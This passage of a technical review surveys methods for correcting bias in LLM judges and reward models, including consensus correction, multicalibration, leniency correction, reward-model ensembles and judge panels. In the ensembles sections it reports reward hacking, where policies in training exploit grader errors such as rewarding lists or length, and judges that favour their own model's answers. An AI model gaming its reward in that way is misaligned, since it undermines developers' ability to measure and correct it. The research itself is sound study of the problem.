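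However, the plain average of the ten judges' ordinary ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings. A developer who can run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings and skip the neural network. UDA could still be useful to someone who can run only one judge at a time, because the trained network can correct that judge's ratings without the others. It helps most when the judge is poor. By my arithmetic on the published figures, two of the ten judges account for more than three quarters of the rise in agreement with the consensus, while GPT-4o's agreement, which was already high, fell slightly.

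The researchers also tried leaving out the judge's own answer. Judges then agreed with each other even more closely, with a standard deviation of 66 points. However, the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, well below the uncorrected figure. Close agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are right.

Averaging helps only if the judges' biases differ. Suppose two generators are equally good, and three judges overrate the first by the amounts below, in Elo points. The correction moves each judge halfway towards the average.

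| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing biases, before | +100 | −80 | +10 | +10 | 190 |
| Opposing biases, after | +55 | −35 | +10 | +10 | 100 |
| Shared bias, before | +100 | +120 | +20 | +80 | 240 |
| Shared bias, after | +90 | +100 | +50 | +80 | 240 |

The total error falls by almost half when the judges have opposing biases, but when they share a bias it stays the same and the fairest judge gets worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model like this one, moving towards the average never increases the total error, but the shared-bias case shows that this is a weak guarantee. They acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a preference that most judges share, which is a real risk because LLM judges often make the same mistakes.

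### Multicalibration with human labels

Human labels can reveal a shared bias. A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often people agree with it. Across all the pairs where it is 80% confident in the first answer, people should prefer that answer 80% of the time. But a judge can pass this test and still favour models from its own family. Suppose it is 80% confident in 1,000 answers from its own family and 1,000 from other families, and people prefer the first set 70% of the time and the second set 90%. The average is 80%, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated.

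*Multicalibration* requires the confidence to be right within each group as well as overall. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to LLM judges with a method called CaLLM. The groups for family preference depend on whether neither answer comes from the judge's family, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. Other groups cover position and length. The researchers also divide the judge's confidence into bands, because a judge might be fair when it is unsure and biased when it is confident. For a group *g*, they define the bias of a judge with confidence *f* as the largest average error in any band *I*:

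$$\text{bias}_g(f) = \max_I \left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f \mid g,\ f \in I\,]\,\right|$$

where *Y* is 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 if they prefer the second. In the example above, the bias is 10 percentage points for both groups. The correction would lower the judge's confidence from 80% to 70% for its own family and raise it to 90% for the others. It would also preserve a real advantage, since the target is the rate at which people actually prefer each family's answers.

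CaLLM doesn't need the groups listed in advance. It takes the judge's confidence and the difference between the embeddings of the two answers, then uses decision trees to search for kinds of comparison where the confidence is consistently wrong. This works only if the embeddings contain enough information about the error. The researchers prove an upper limit on the remaining bias, with one part for imperfect calibration and others for what the embeddings miss about the group and about the judge's errors. The unavoidable part is a product, so it is small if the embeddings capture either the group or the errors well.

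Telling the method which pairs belong to the group removes everything that depends on the embeddings. The limit then becomes

$$\text{bias}_g(f) \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_g}{P(g,\ f \in I)}$$

where *α* is the calibration error that the method still allows, *τ<sub>g</sub>* measures how much random variation to expect in the group, and the denominator is the share of all pairs that fall in both the group and the band. The guarantee is weak for rare groups. Take *α* = 0.01, a typical value of 0.2 for *f*(1 − *f*), and a group that contains 10% of all pairs, a fifth of them in the band. The limit is about 7 percentage points. For a group with 1% of all pairs it is about 22 points, which would allow a large bias.

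The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of comparisons, with Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. They counted Llama models as part of its family because Meta developed them too. One set, with 73,900 comparisons about safety, had no answers from the judge's family. For the other four sets, the table gives the largest calibration error in any family group, in percent.

| Data | Pairs | Original judge | CaLLM | CaLLM with named groups |
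|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena conversations | 53,800 | 16.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Frick and colleagues' Arena pairs | 10,200 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The median reduction from CaLLM without named groups was 46%, ranging from 84% on the largest set to 1% on the smallest. The method seems to need thousands of labelled pairs to make much difference. Naming the groups helped only a little with family preference, probably because decision trees could already identify the family groups from the embeddings about 98% of the time. Naming them helped much more with length, cutting the remaining error by about a third on average.

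These figures may be weaker evidence about family preference than they appear. On both Arena sets, the original judge had exactly the same error for the family groups as for the position groups. The most likely explanation is that the measure was picking up an error common to nearly all comparisons, such as general overconfidence. Results from *temperature scaling*, which makes every confidence more or less extreme by the same rule, regardless of group, support this explanation. On the larger Arena set, it reduced log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, from 0.76 to 0.64, about three quarters of the improvement CaLLM achieved by reducing it to 0.60. CaLLM had lower group errors than temperature scaling in every comparison, so correcting by group does help, but it is unclear how much of that extra benefit came from correcting favouritism towards Meta's models.

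CaLLM also made the judge more accurate. Agreement with the human labels rose from 63% to 68% on the larger Arena set and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench, where the labels are checked for correctness. The average gain over the five sets was 4.6 points. A simple length correction or judging each pair in both orders achieved less.

The experiments used separate prompts for fitting and testing but didn't separate the generators, so they don't show whether a correction fitted to today's models will work for next year's, even within the same family. A developer also has to decide whose labels to use. With Arena votes, CaLLM would make the judge favour long answers as voters do, since it treats any disagreement with the votes as an error.

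### Correcting for lenient judges

When each answer is either right or wrong, a developer can estimate a judge's error rates and use them to work out a generator's real success rate. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this on feedback for 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on the programs, and the same fourteen judged whether every piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them.

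The judges were far too lenient. Most accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. If *g* is the share of a generator's feedback that is valid, *v*<sup>+</sup> is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and *v*<sup>−</sup> is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects, the judge's overall acceptance rate is

$$P = g\,v^{+} + (1-g)(1-v^{-})$$

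A grader that accepts 97% of correct answers (*v*<sup>+</sup> = 0.97) and rejects only 25% of wrong ones (*v*<sup>−</sup> = 0.25) accepts 94.8% of answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time, and 92.6% from one that is right 80% of the time. This leniency shrinks a 10-point gap in accuracy to a 2.2-point gap in acceptance, so even a small preference for the weaker generator could reverse the order.

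If the judge's error rates are known, the equation can be solved for *g*:

$$g = \frac{P - (1 - v^{-})}{v^{+} + v^{-} - 1}$$

For the first generator, this gives (0.948 − 0.75)/0.22 = 0.90, the correct value. Jain and colleagues estimated all 14 values of *g* and 28 error rates together from the 196 acceptance rates of 14 judges on 14 generators. Their loss function rewards a good fit to the acceptance rates and penalises departures from the human labels, with the heaviest weight on *v*<sup>−</sup>.

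They compared the regression with two ways of combining votes. A majority vote accepts feedback if at least 8 of the 14 judges do. A *minority veto* rejects it if at least 4 judges do, which makes up for some of the leniency.

| Method | Largest error in a generator's success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
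| Minority veto, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled generators | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled generators | 1.2 |

The contrast between 14.8 and 1.2 exaggerates the regression's benefit. In the original data, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing, mostly because the judges hadn't followed the required output format, and the majority vote counted missing verdicts as rejections. Repairing the format errors cut the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points. The regression and the minority veto were both much less sensitive to missing verdicts. But the veto also relied on human labels, which the researchers used to choose four votes as the best threshold.

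The last figure in the table also isn't quite comparable with the others. Fitting uses five of the six labelled generators and leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. The success rates were also easy to guess, since five of the six lay between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each generator's rate as the average of the other five, without any judge, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression does better, but a set of generators with more varied success rates would be a more convincing test.

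More than a quarter of the invalid feedback passed all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could have caught it, even one that let a single judge reject an answer. The regression avoids this problem because it estimates the number of mistakes without identifying each one. That is enough for a leaderboard, but not for choosing the better of two answers in training.

For generator preference, the main weakness is the assumption that a judge has the same error rates for every generator, which fails when a judge is more lenient towards its own answers. In the coding experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's leniency towards its own programs added about 2 percentage points to its pass rate. Correcting its verdicts with the error rate for unrelated models would remove less than 0.1 points of that.

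*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds a judge's error rates into the estimate, and an extension lets those rates vary by kind of output. A developer could use this to set separate error rates for answers from the judge's own model family. Estimating those rates requires human labels for that family's answers, which a newly released model doesn't have.

### How many human labels a judge can save

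The safest approach is to have human experts label some of the new generator's own answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, the judge accepts 91% and human experts accept 85%. The judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 84%. This corrects for generator preference whatever its cause, because the sample measures the judge's error on that generator's answers.

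The judge's verdicts make the estimate more precise than the 200 human labels would be alone. How much they help depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best weighting of the two sources, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls from *n* to

$$n\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

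A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Let the new model be wrong on a share *q* of questions, and let the judge give the wrong verdict equally often. The judge is most useful if it catches every one of the model's mistakes, so that all its own errors are rejections of correct answers. Even then,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1 - 2q}{2(1-q)}$$

which is always less than one half. If both are wrong 10% of the time, *ρ*² is 0.44, and the judge reduces 1,000 human labels to about 556. The problem is that half of the judge's rejections are mistaken, however rare its errors are overall.

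Real judges usually save fewer labels. If a judge has the typical error rates that Jain and colleagues found and evaluates a generator that is right 90% of the time, its *ρ*² is only 0.09, and it would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 910. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues also found savings below the theoretical limit.

The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly more accurate than the generator, such as when a frontier model grades a much smaller one or when answers are easier to check than to produce. It also doesn't rule out the larger reductions in human labels that Jain and colleagues report, but those depend on assuming that a judge treats a new generator like the old ones. A developer who won't make that assumption should expect to collect at least half as many human labels as they would need without a judge, if the new model is at least as capable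 as its judge.

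## Ensembles of reward models

Averaging several reward models requires no human labels beyond the preference data a developer already has, whereas calibrating a grader against people requires human labels, preferably for each new language model it grades. Averaging reliably reduces random error, but it reduces the preference for particular language models only if the reward models favour different ones.

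### What averaging can remove

Suppose reward model *i* scores an answer from one particular generator as

$$s_i = q + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where *q* is the answer's quality, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the reward model's preference for that generator, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is noise that varies from answer to answer. Let the noise have variance *σ*², and let *ρ* be the correlation between the noise of any two members. The average of *k* members is then

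$$\bar{s} = q + \bar{b} + \bar{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{Var}(\bar{\varepsilon}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With five members and uncorrelated noise, the variance falls to a fifth of *σ*². If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only to 0.6*σ*², and adding more members can't bring it below 0.5*σ*².

The preference term doesn't shrink as *k* grows. If three members have preferences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 for the generator, their average is 0.8, so the ensemble is as biased as a typical member. If the preferences are instead 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, the average is zero, so the ensemble is unbiased even though each member is biased.

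Averaging can even make a shared preference more harmful, because it reduces the noise that sometimes lets the less favoured of two equally good answers win. If the noise in each score is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single reward model that adds 0.8 to its favoured generator's scores picks that generator's answer 71% of the time. An ensemble of five such models with independent noise picks it 90% of the time.

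Reward models tend to favour answers from their own base model, so one design is to build the ensemble's members on different model families. Suppose three members, built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each give 0.6 extra points to their own family and nothing to the others. Averaging their scores gives each of the three families 0.2 extra points. Comparisons between those families are fair, but a Mistral answer has a 0.2-point disadvantage against each of them.

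Mixing families also does not correct a preference that reward models share across families. If all five reward models tested by Zhu and colleagues overrated the small Gemma model, their reported Mismatch Degrees correspond to win rates for it of about 79%, 74%, 73%, 71% and 51%, compared with the 42% implied by Arena votes. The plain average of the five is 70%, and no weighted average could be lower than 51%. Averaging the scores instead of the win rates would give a somewhat different figure, but an ensemble can cancel little of the error if all five models err in the same direction.

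### Ways of combining scores

The mean is the simplest rule. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious ones. The first takes the lowest score that any member gives, and the second subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

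Both are meant for training. A model in training can raise the mean score by finding answers that one faulty member overrates, but it can raise the minimum only by finding answers that every member scores above the previous minimum.

These cautious rules can introduce their own bias into a leaderboard. The table shows the extra credit a generator would get under each rule in the two three-member examples, with *λ* = 0.5 and no noise.

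| Rule | Preferences 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | Preferences 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.80 | 0 |
| Median | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| Minimum | +0.70 | −0.40 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | +0.80 | −0.16 |

No rule for combining scores helps much when the reward models share the same bias. When their biases cancel out, the mean is fair, but the minimum and the variance penalty lower the generator's score. A model with an unusual style could therefore drop in the ranking only because the reward models score it differently from one another.

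The minimum and the median also need scores on a common scale. Each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which makes no difference when the mean is used to compare two answers to the same prompt but can change which member's score is the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. When members come from different developers, their scores can also differ in spread. A member whose scores cover a much wider range than the others' will dominate the mean, so developers should rescale the scores before averaging them.

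A developer with some labelled answers can instead train a model to combine the scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten LLM judges that each scored one aspect of an answer, such as truthfulness or clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in the target ratings, the plain mean explained 50%, and a small neural network explained 58%. The researchers then distorted some judges' scores, for example by making them too generous. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations were fairly stable.

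This is only weak evidence about generator preference. The distortions did not change how each judge ranked the answers, whereas favouring one generator does. Also, the target ratings came from a language model playing 14 personas, so the network would have learned any preference that model had.

### Averaging weights

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues avoided this extra compute in *WARM* (2024) by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. They trained several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order and settings such as the learning rate. They then averaged each weight across the models to produce a single reward model.

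Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough for their weights to be averaged without losing accuracy. This is surprising, since neural networks aren't linear and averaging the weights of two good networks often produces a useless one. Averaging networks trained separately from scratch does reduce accuracy.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the weights of reward models keeps the features that all the runs learned and weakens what individual runs memorised from wrong labels. According to their analysis, averaging scores protects less against wrong labels. In their summarisation experiments, a model trained with the weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, by their reference measure of preference.

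The WARM paper didn't test generator preference, but the method looks poorly suited to correcting it. WARM can't mix base models, because all its members need the same pretraining. A preference inherited from the base model is likely to be present in every run, and weight averaging keeps the features that all runs share.

### The founding experiments

Most research on ensembles has been about *reward hacking*, in which a model under training (the *policy*) learns to exploit errors in its grader. Coste and colleagues studied this using a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, in place of human judgement. They used its choices on 46,000 prompts to train much smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

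Each ensemble had five members trained on identical data. They differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The researchers used the ensembles with *best-of-n* sampling and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers, up to 12,500 here, and the grader picks the one with the highest score.

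In best-of-*n* sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final score from the large reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With noisy labels, selecting answers by the ensemble's mean score still produced worse answers beyond a certain *n*. Using the minimum score or penalizing variance prevented this.

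Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but stopping it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Adding ensemble members beyond four or five had little benefit.

This design favoured ensembles. The flipped labels had no pattern, so the members didn't learn a common preference from them. Both answers in each training pair also came from the same language model, so the data contained no comparisons between models.

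Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences to test how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. One kind of ensemble had five members from the same pretraining run, and the other had one member from each of the five runs.

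The table shows how often the best-of-*n* answer beat an ordinary answer from the same policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| Task | Parameters | Single reward model | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
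| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant answers | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles with different pretraining did best in all six cases, usually beating ensembles with shared pretraining by one to four points, even though the pretraining runs were very similar. Members built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma would also differ in architecture and training data, so their errors might be even less similar.

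Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited the weaker ensembles. When the ensemble members had 220 million parameters each and came from different pretraining runs, loosening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point lowered the larger reward model's average score for summaries from −0.34 to −0.82. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so its scores may not have reflected all of the reward hacking. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on those data, revealed more of it.

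The researchers then looked for patterns that training had introduced into the policies' outputs. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training with the ensemble, around 50% of the policy's answers were. Three of the five members had the same effect when used alone, and the other two evidently didn't do enough to offset this preference in the ensemble. Summaries roughly doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled. When the reward was for factual accuracy, every member and the ensemble pushed the policy towards short summaries with few numbers.

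Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree about borderline answers but make the same errors on answers unlike their training data. If so, disagreement is a poor warning of those errors. The variance penalty does not correct the score of an answer that every member overrates by the same amount.

### From reward hacking to generator preference

These two studies tested whether averaging reduces reward hacking, whether pretraining the members differently helps, and whether errors the members share remain. Neither compared how an ensemble scored different generators, so applying their results to generator preference is an inference.

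Another experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues gives the inference some support. One reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and other reward models scored that summary. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, an average summary scored 0.67. The chosen summary scored 2.88 from the model that picked it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore measured 89% of the improvement that the first model did, and models with different pretraining measured 76%.

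Reward models with the same pretraining also agreed on the best of the 64 summaries 43% of the time, compared with 26% for those with different pretraining. This is direct evidence that reward models that share pretraining overrate the same answers. But all the summaries came from one policy, so the experiment can't show whether the reward models would favour a related generator over an unrelated one. Malik and colleagues tested that separately and found a small preference for the base model's answers, though they didn't combine the reward models into an ensemble.

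There is also a mathematical argument that averaging reward models preserves the preferences they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models drawn independently from one training process. As the number *n* of models grows, a policy trained on their mean reward approaches the performance of one trained on the average reward of the whole process. The error shrinks like 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many models. If the process is biased on average, the policy approaches the biased result. The paper proves this for ideal training and includes no experiments with ensembles.

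Their analysis also explains why a small shared preference can matter in training. In the ideal solution, an undeserved bonus of *b* multiplies an answer's probability, relative to answers without the bonus, by *e*<sup>*b*/*λ*</sup>, where *λ* is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. A bonus of 0.8 multiplies it by 2.2 when *λ* is 1 and by about 3,000 when *λ* is 0.1. A bonus for a habit such as writing lists has this effect because only some answers receive it. If all of the policy's answers received the same bonus, it would cancel out.

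### Newer ensembles

Many newer ensembles still use one base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten scoring layers on a single frozen copy of Gemma-2B-IT. This takes little compute, but all ten layers score the same internal representation of an answer, so they are likely to share any preferences that come from Gemma. Other recent studies use ensembles mainly as a baseline for a new method. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) includes five-member ensembles with all three of Coste and colleagues' rules, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) includes one that uses the lowest of several scores from a single model.

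*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for text and images, combines reward models built on different base models. One member uses Qwen2.5-VL 7B, another uses InternVL3 8B, and a third uses Qwen3 8B and was trained only on text. The table shows average accuracy on benchmarks where the grader picks the better of two answers.

| Reward model | Image and text benchmarks | Text-only benchmarks |
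|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Mean of the two | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Mean, weighted by accuracy | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Mean, with Qwen3 added for text | 82.6 | 82.7 |

The plain mean did better than weighting the members by their accuracy on held-out data. Combining models with different strengths clearly helped, although the two-member mean was slightly worse than InternVL3 alone on text. The results don't show how the ensemble treated different generators. The members are also less varied than their names suggest, since InternVL3 8B contains a Qwen2.5 language model.

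*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about whether reward models' biases differ enough to cancel out. The researchers tested five reward models, four of them recent, and found that scores depended on how closely an answer resembled the writing style of particular language models. This bias is close to generator preference, and an ensemble would remove it only if its members favoured different styles.

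The direction of length bias did differ between reward models. The researchers used a language model to make correct answers to school maths problems wordier without changing the result. This made an older reward model built on DeBERTa more likely to choose the correct answer and several newer ones less likely to, apparently because the newer models' developers had overcorrected for the usual preference for long answers.

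An ensemble of old and new models might therefore have little length bias overall, if the two biases were about equally strong. But the DeBERTa model did no better than chance on these problems when answers were of ordinary length, so adding it would make the ensemble less accurate. Fein and colleagues point out that ensembles can't pick out and remove one unwanted feature, so a combination chosen to balance length could still favour a particular model's style.

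No published study seems to have tested whether an ensemble has less generator preference than its members. The test would take fairly little work, because Malik and colleagues have already collected suitable scores. Researchers could put those scores on a common scale and average them to see how much the members' preferences for each base model offset one another. They would also need human win rates for the same generators to see whether the members share a preference that averaging does not remove.

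## Panels of LLM judges

In a panel of LLM judges, as in a reward model ensemble, several judges grade the same answer and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The evidence is more direct for panels than for ensembles, because researchers have measured how much self-preference remains when a model judging its own answers has only one vote among several.

### How panels combine verdicts

Panels usually combine yes-or-no verdicts by majority vote and scores by taking the mean. A leaderboard can instead draw one judge at random for each comparison, as Artificial Analysis does for GDPval-AA. Over many comparisons, a random draw gives each generator the same average bonus as averaging the judges' votes would, but runs only one judge per comparison.

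Panels are meant to dilute any one judge's bias. Suppose five judges compare two equally good answers, one of which the first judge wrote. That judge always votes for its own answer, and the other four vote at random. Its answer gets 60% of the votes on average. Under majority rule, the answer needs only two of the other four votes and wins 69% of the time, so majority rule dilutes the bias less than averaging the votes does.

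A majority vote corrects one judge's bias much better when the other judges can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose that each of five judges overlooks 10% of failures, except that one overlooks 50% of the failures in its own answers. If the judges err independently, a majority vote overlooks 2.8% of that judge's failures and 0.9% of everyone else's. The unfair advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 2. The ratio between the two rates falls only from 5 to about 3.3, so it can stay high even when the panel removes most of the distortion.

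### The first panels

In early 2024 the default judge was GPT-4, which was expensive and seemed to favour its own answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere (2024) proposed a Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) made of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Running all three cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

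Most of their tests used factual questions with a reference answer. For each generator, they measured the difference between its accuracy according to a judge and its accuracy according to human annotators. A judge that was equally lenient towards every generator would have the same difference for each, so the spread of the differences measures how unevenly the judge treats them. The standard deviation was 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. On one set of 125 questions, each member of the panel was more generous to its own answers than any other judge was. The panel's lower spread is expected if combining judges dilutes their self-preference, but the spread also reflects unevenness unrelated to self-preference.

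They also ranked nine generators on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena voters ranked it fourth. The published rank correlations imply that GPT-4 misordered 6 of the 36 pairs of generators and the panel misordered 4, a small difference.

GPT-4 judged the factual questions poorly partly because of the prompt. On one dataset, its agreement with annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.627, compared with 0.763 for the panel. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's kappa to 0.725 but lowered the panel's to 0.699.

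*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the Arena-Hard paper, tests a panel of two judges. It combines the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo, the benchmark's usual judge, with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then measures how far each GPT and Claude model moves from its place in the Arena ranking. Positive numbers mean that the judge ranked the model higher than voters did.

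| Generator | GPT-4-Turbo alone | With Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |

The average shift went from +0.6 to −0.4 for GPT models and, as published, from −0.8 to +0.4 for Claude models. The published Claude averages seem to divide by five instead of four; dividing by four gives −1.0 and +0.5. The second judge removed the tilt towards OpenAI but didn't make the ranking of these models more accurate. The shifts add up to 7 places with one judge and 8 with two. Claude 2.1 alone accounts for the new tilt towards Anthropic. With nine models and no margins of error, this is weak evidence that the pairing reduced self-preference.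 The comparison also leaves out Google's models, which a Gemini judge is most likely to favour.

Across 20 generators, the rank correlation with Arena was 0.932 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 0.952 with Gemini and 0.965 with the two combined. The researchers tested four judges and combined the two that agreed best with the Arena ranking, so part of the pair's advantage may come from that choice.

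### How a committee grades its own members

Pombal and colleagues ran the most direct test in their study of rubrics. They formed a panel from the largest judge in each of five model families and accepted a verdict when at least three of the five agreed. They then calculated the harmful self-preference ratio for each member's answers twice, once with that member judging alone and once with the panel judging.

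| Member | LiveCodeBench: alone | LiveCodeBench: committee | IFEval: alone | IFEval: committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On LiveCodeBench, where hidden tests show whether each program works, the ratio fell significantly for four of the five members. On IFEval it mostly fell too, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The margins of error there are wide, and for GPT-5 they range from a drop of 1.49 to a rise of 0.69.

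The ratio fell significantly for four committee members on LiveCodeBench, but only GPT-5 and Claude moved closer to 1, the ratio of a fair grader. Gemma was almost exactly fair when it judged alone, but the committee overlooked Gemma's failures less than half as often as other generators'. Llama went from moderately favoured to strongly disfavoured.

The most likely reason is that some generators' mistakes are easier to spot. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that weaker generators' failures on LiveCodeBench tend to be obvious. A weak judge misses many of these, but a committee with strong members catches them, which pushes the ratio for a weak generator below 1. Part of GPT-5's remaining 4.18 may likewise be due only to its bugs being subtle. A cleaner test would replace GPT-5 on the committee with an equally skilled judge from another family and measure how much the committee's verdicts on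 GPT-5's programs change.

Pombal and colleagues attribute part of the remaining bias to shared mistakes. They looked at tests that every generator had failed, so the only correct verdict was "fail". If the judges' mistakes were independent, their agreement on these verdicts would be about 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.154 over 1,850 verdicts on LiveCodeBench and 0.308 over only 60 on IFEval. The judges therefore tended to pass the same failed answers, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. But shared mistakes favour a generator only if they happen more often with its answers than with others', and the agreement figure doesn't measure that.

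It is less clear which properties of a panel help. The researchers conclude that accurate judges matter most and that a variety of families matters a little. Their analysis covers all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges drawn from their 12. However, it models the average ratio of the members judging alone, not the ratio of the committee's vote. Committees with more accurate judges also had members with higher ratios, the opposite of what the researchers' conclusion implies. On LiveCodeBench, ten extra points of average accuracy went with a ratio about 1.8 higher, probably because GPT-5 was both the most accurate judge and the most biased.

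In the committee table, GPT-5's ratio fell by four fifths because the other members outvoted it on many of its own failures. A panel therefore helps most when one member has a strong bias and the others can catch the mistakes it overlooks. Adding members that miss the same mistakes changes little.

On IFEval, dropping the criteria on which a panel's judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. This won't help with biases that most judges share, because those biases lead the judges to agree.

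### The effective number of votes

If judges share mistakes, a panel of nine carries less information than nine independent judges would. The *effective number of votes* expresses how much less. Let *k* be the number of judges and *φ̄* the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the panel's average error is then *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*)/*k*, which is the averaging formula for ensembles in another form. With *n* independent judges it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

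$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

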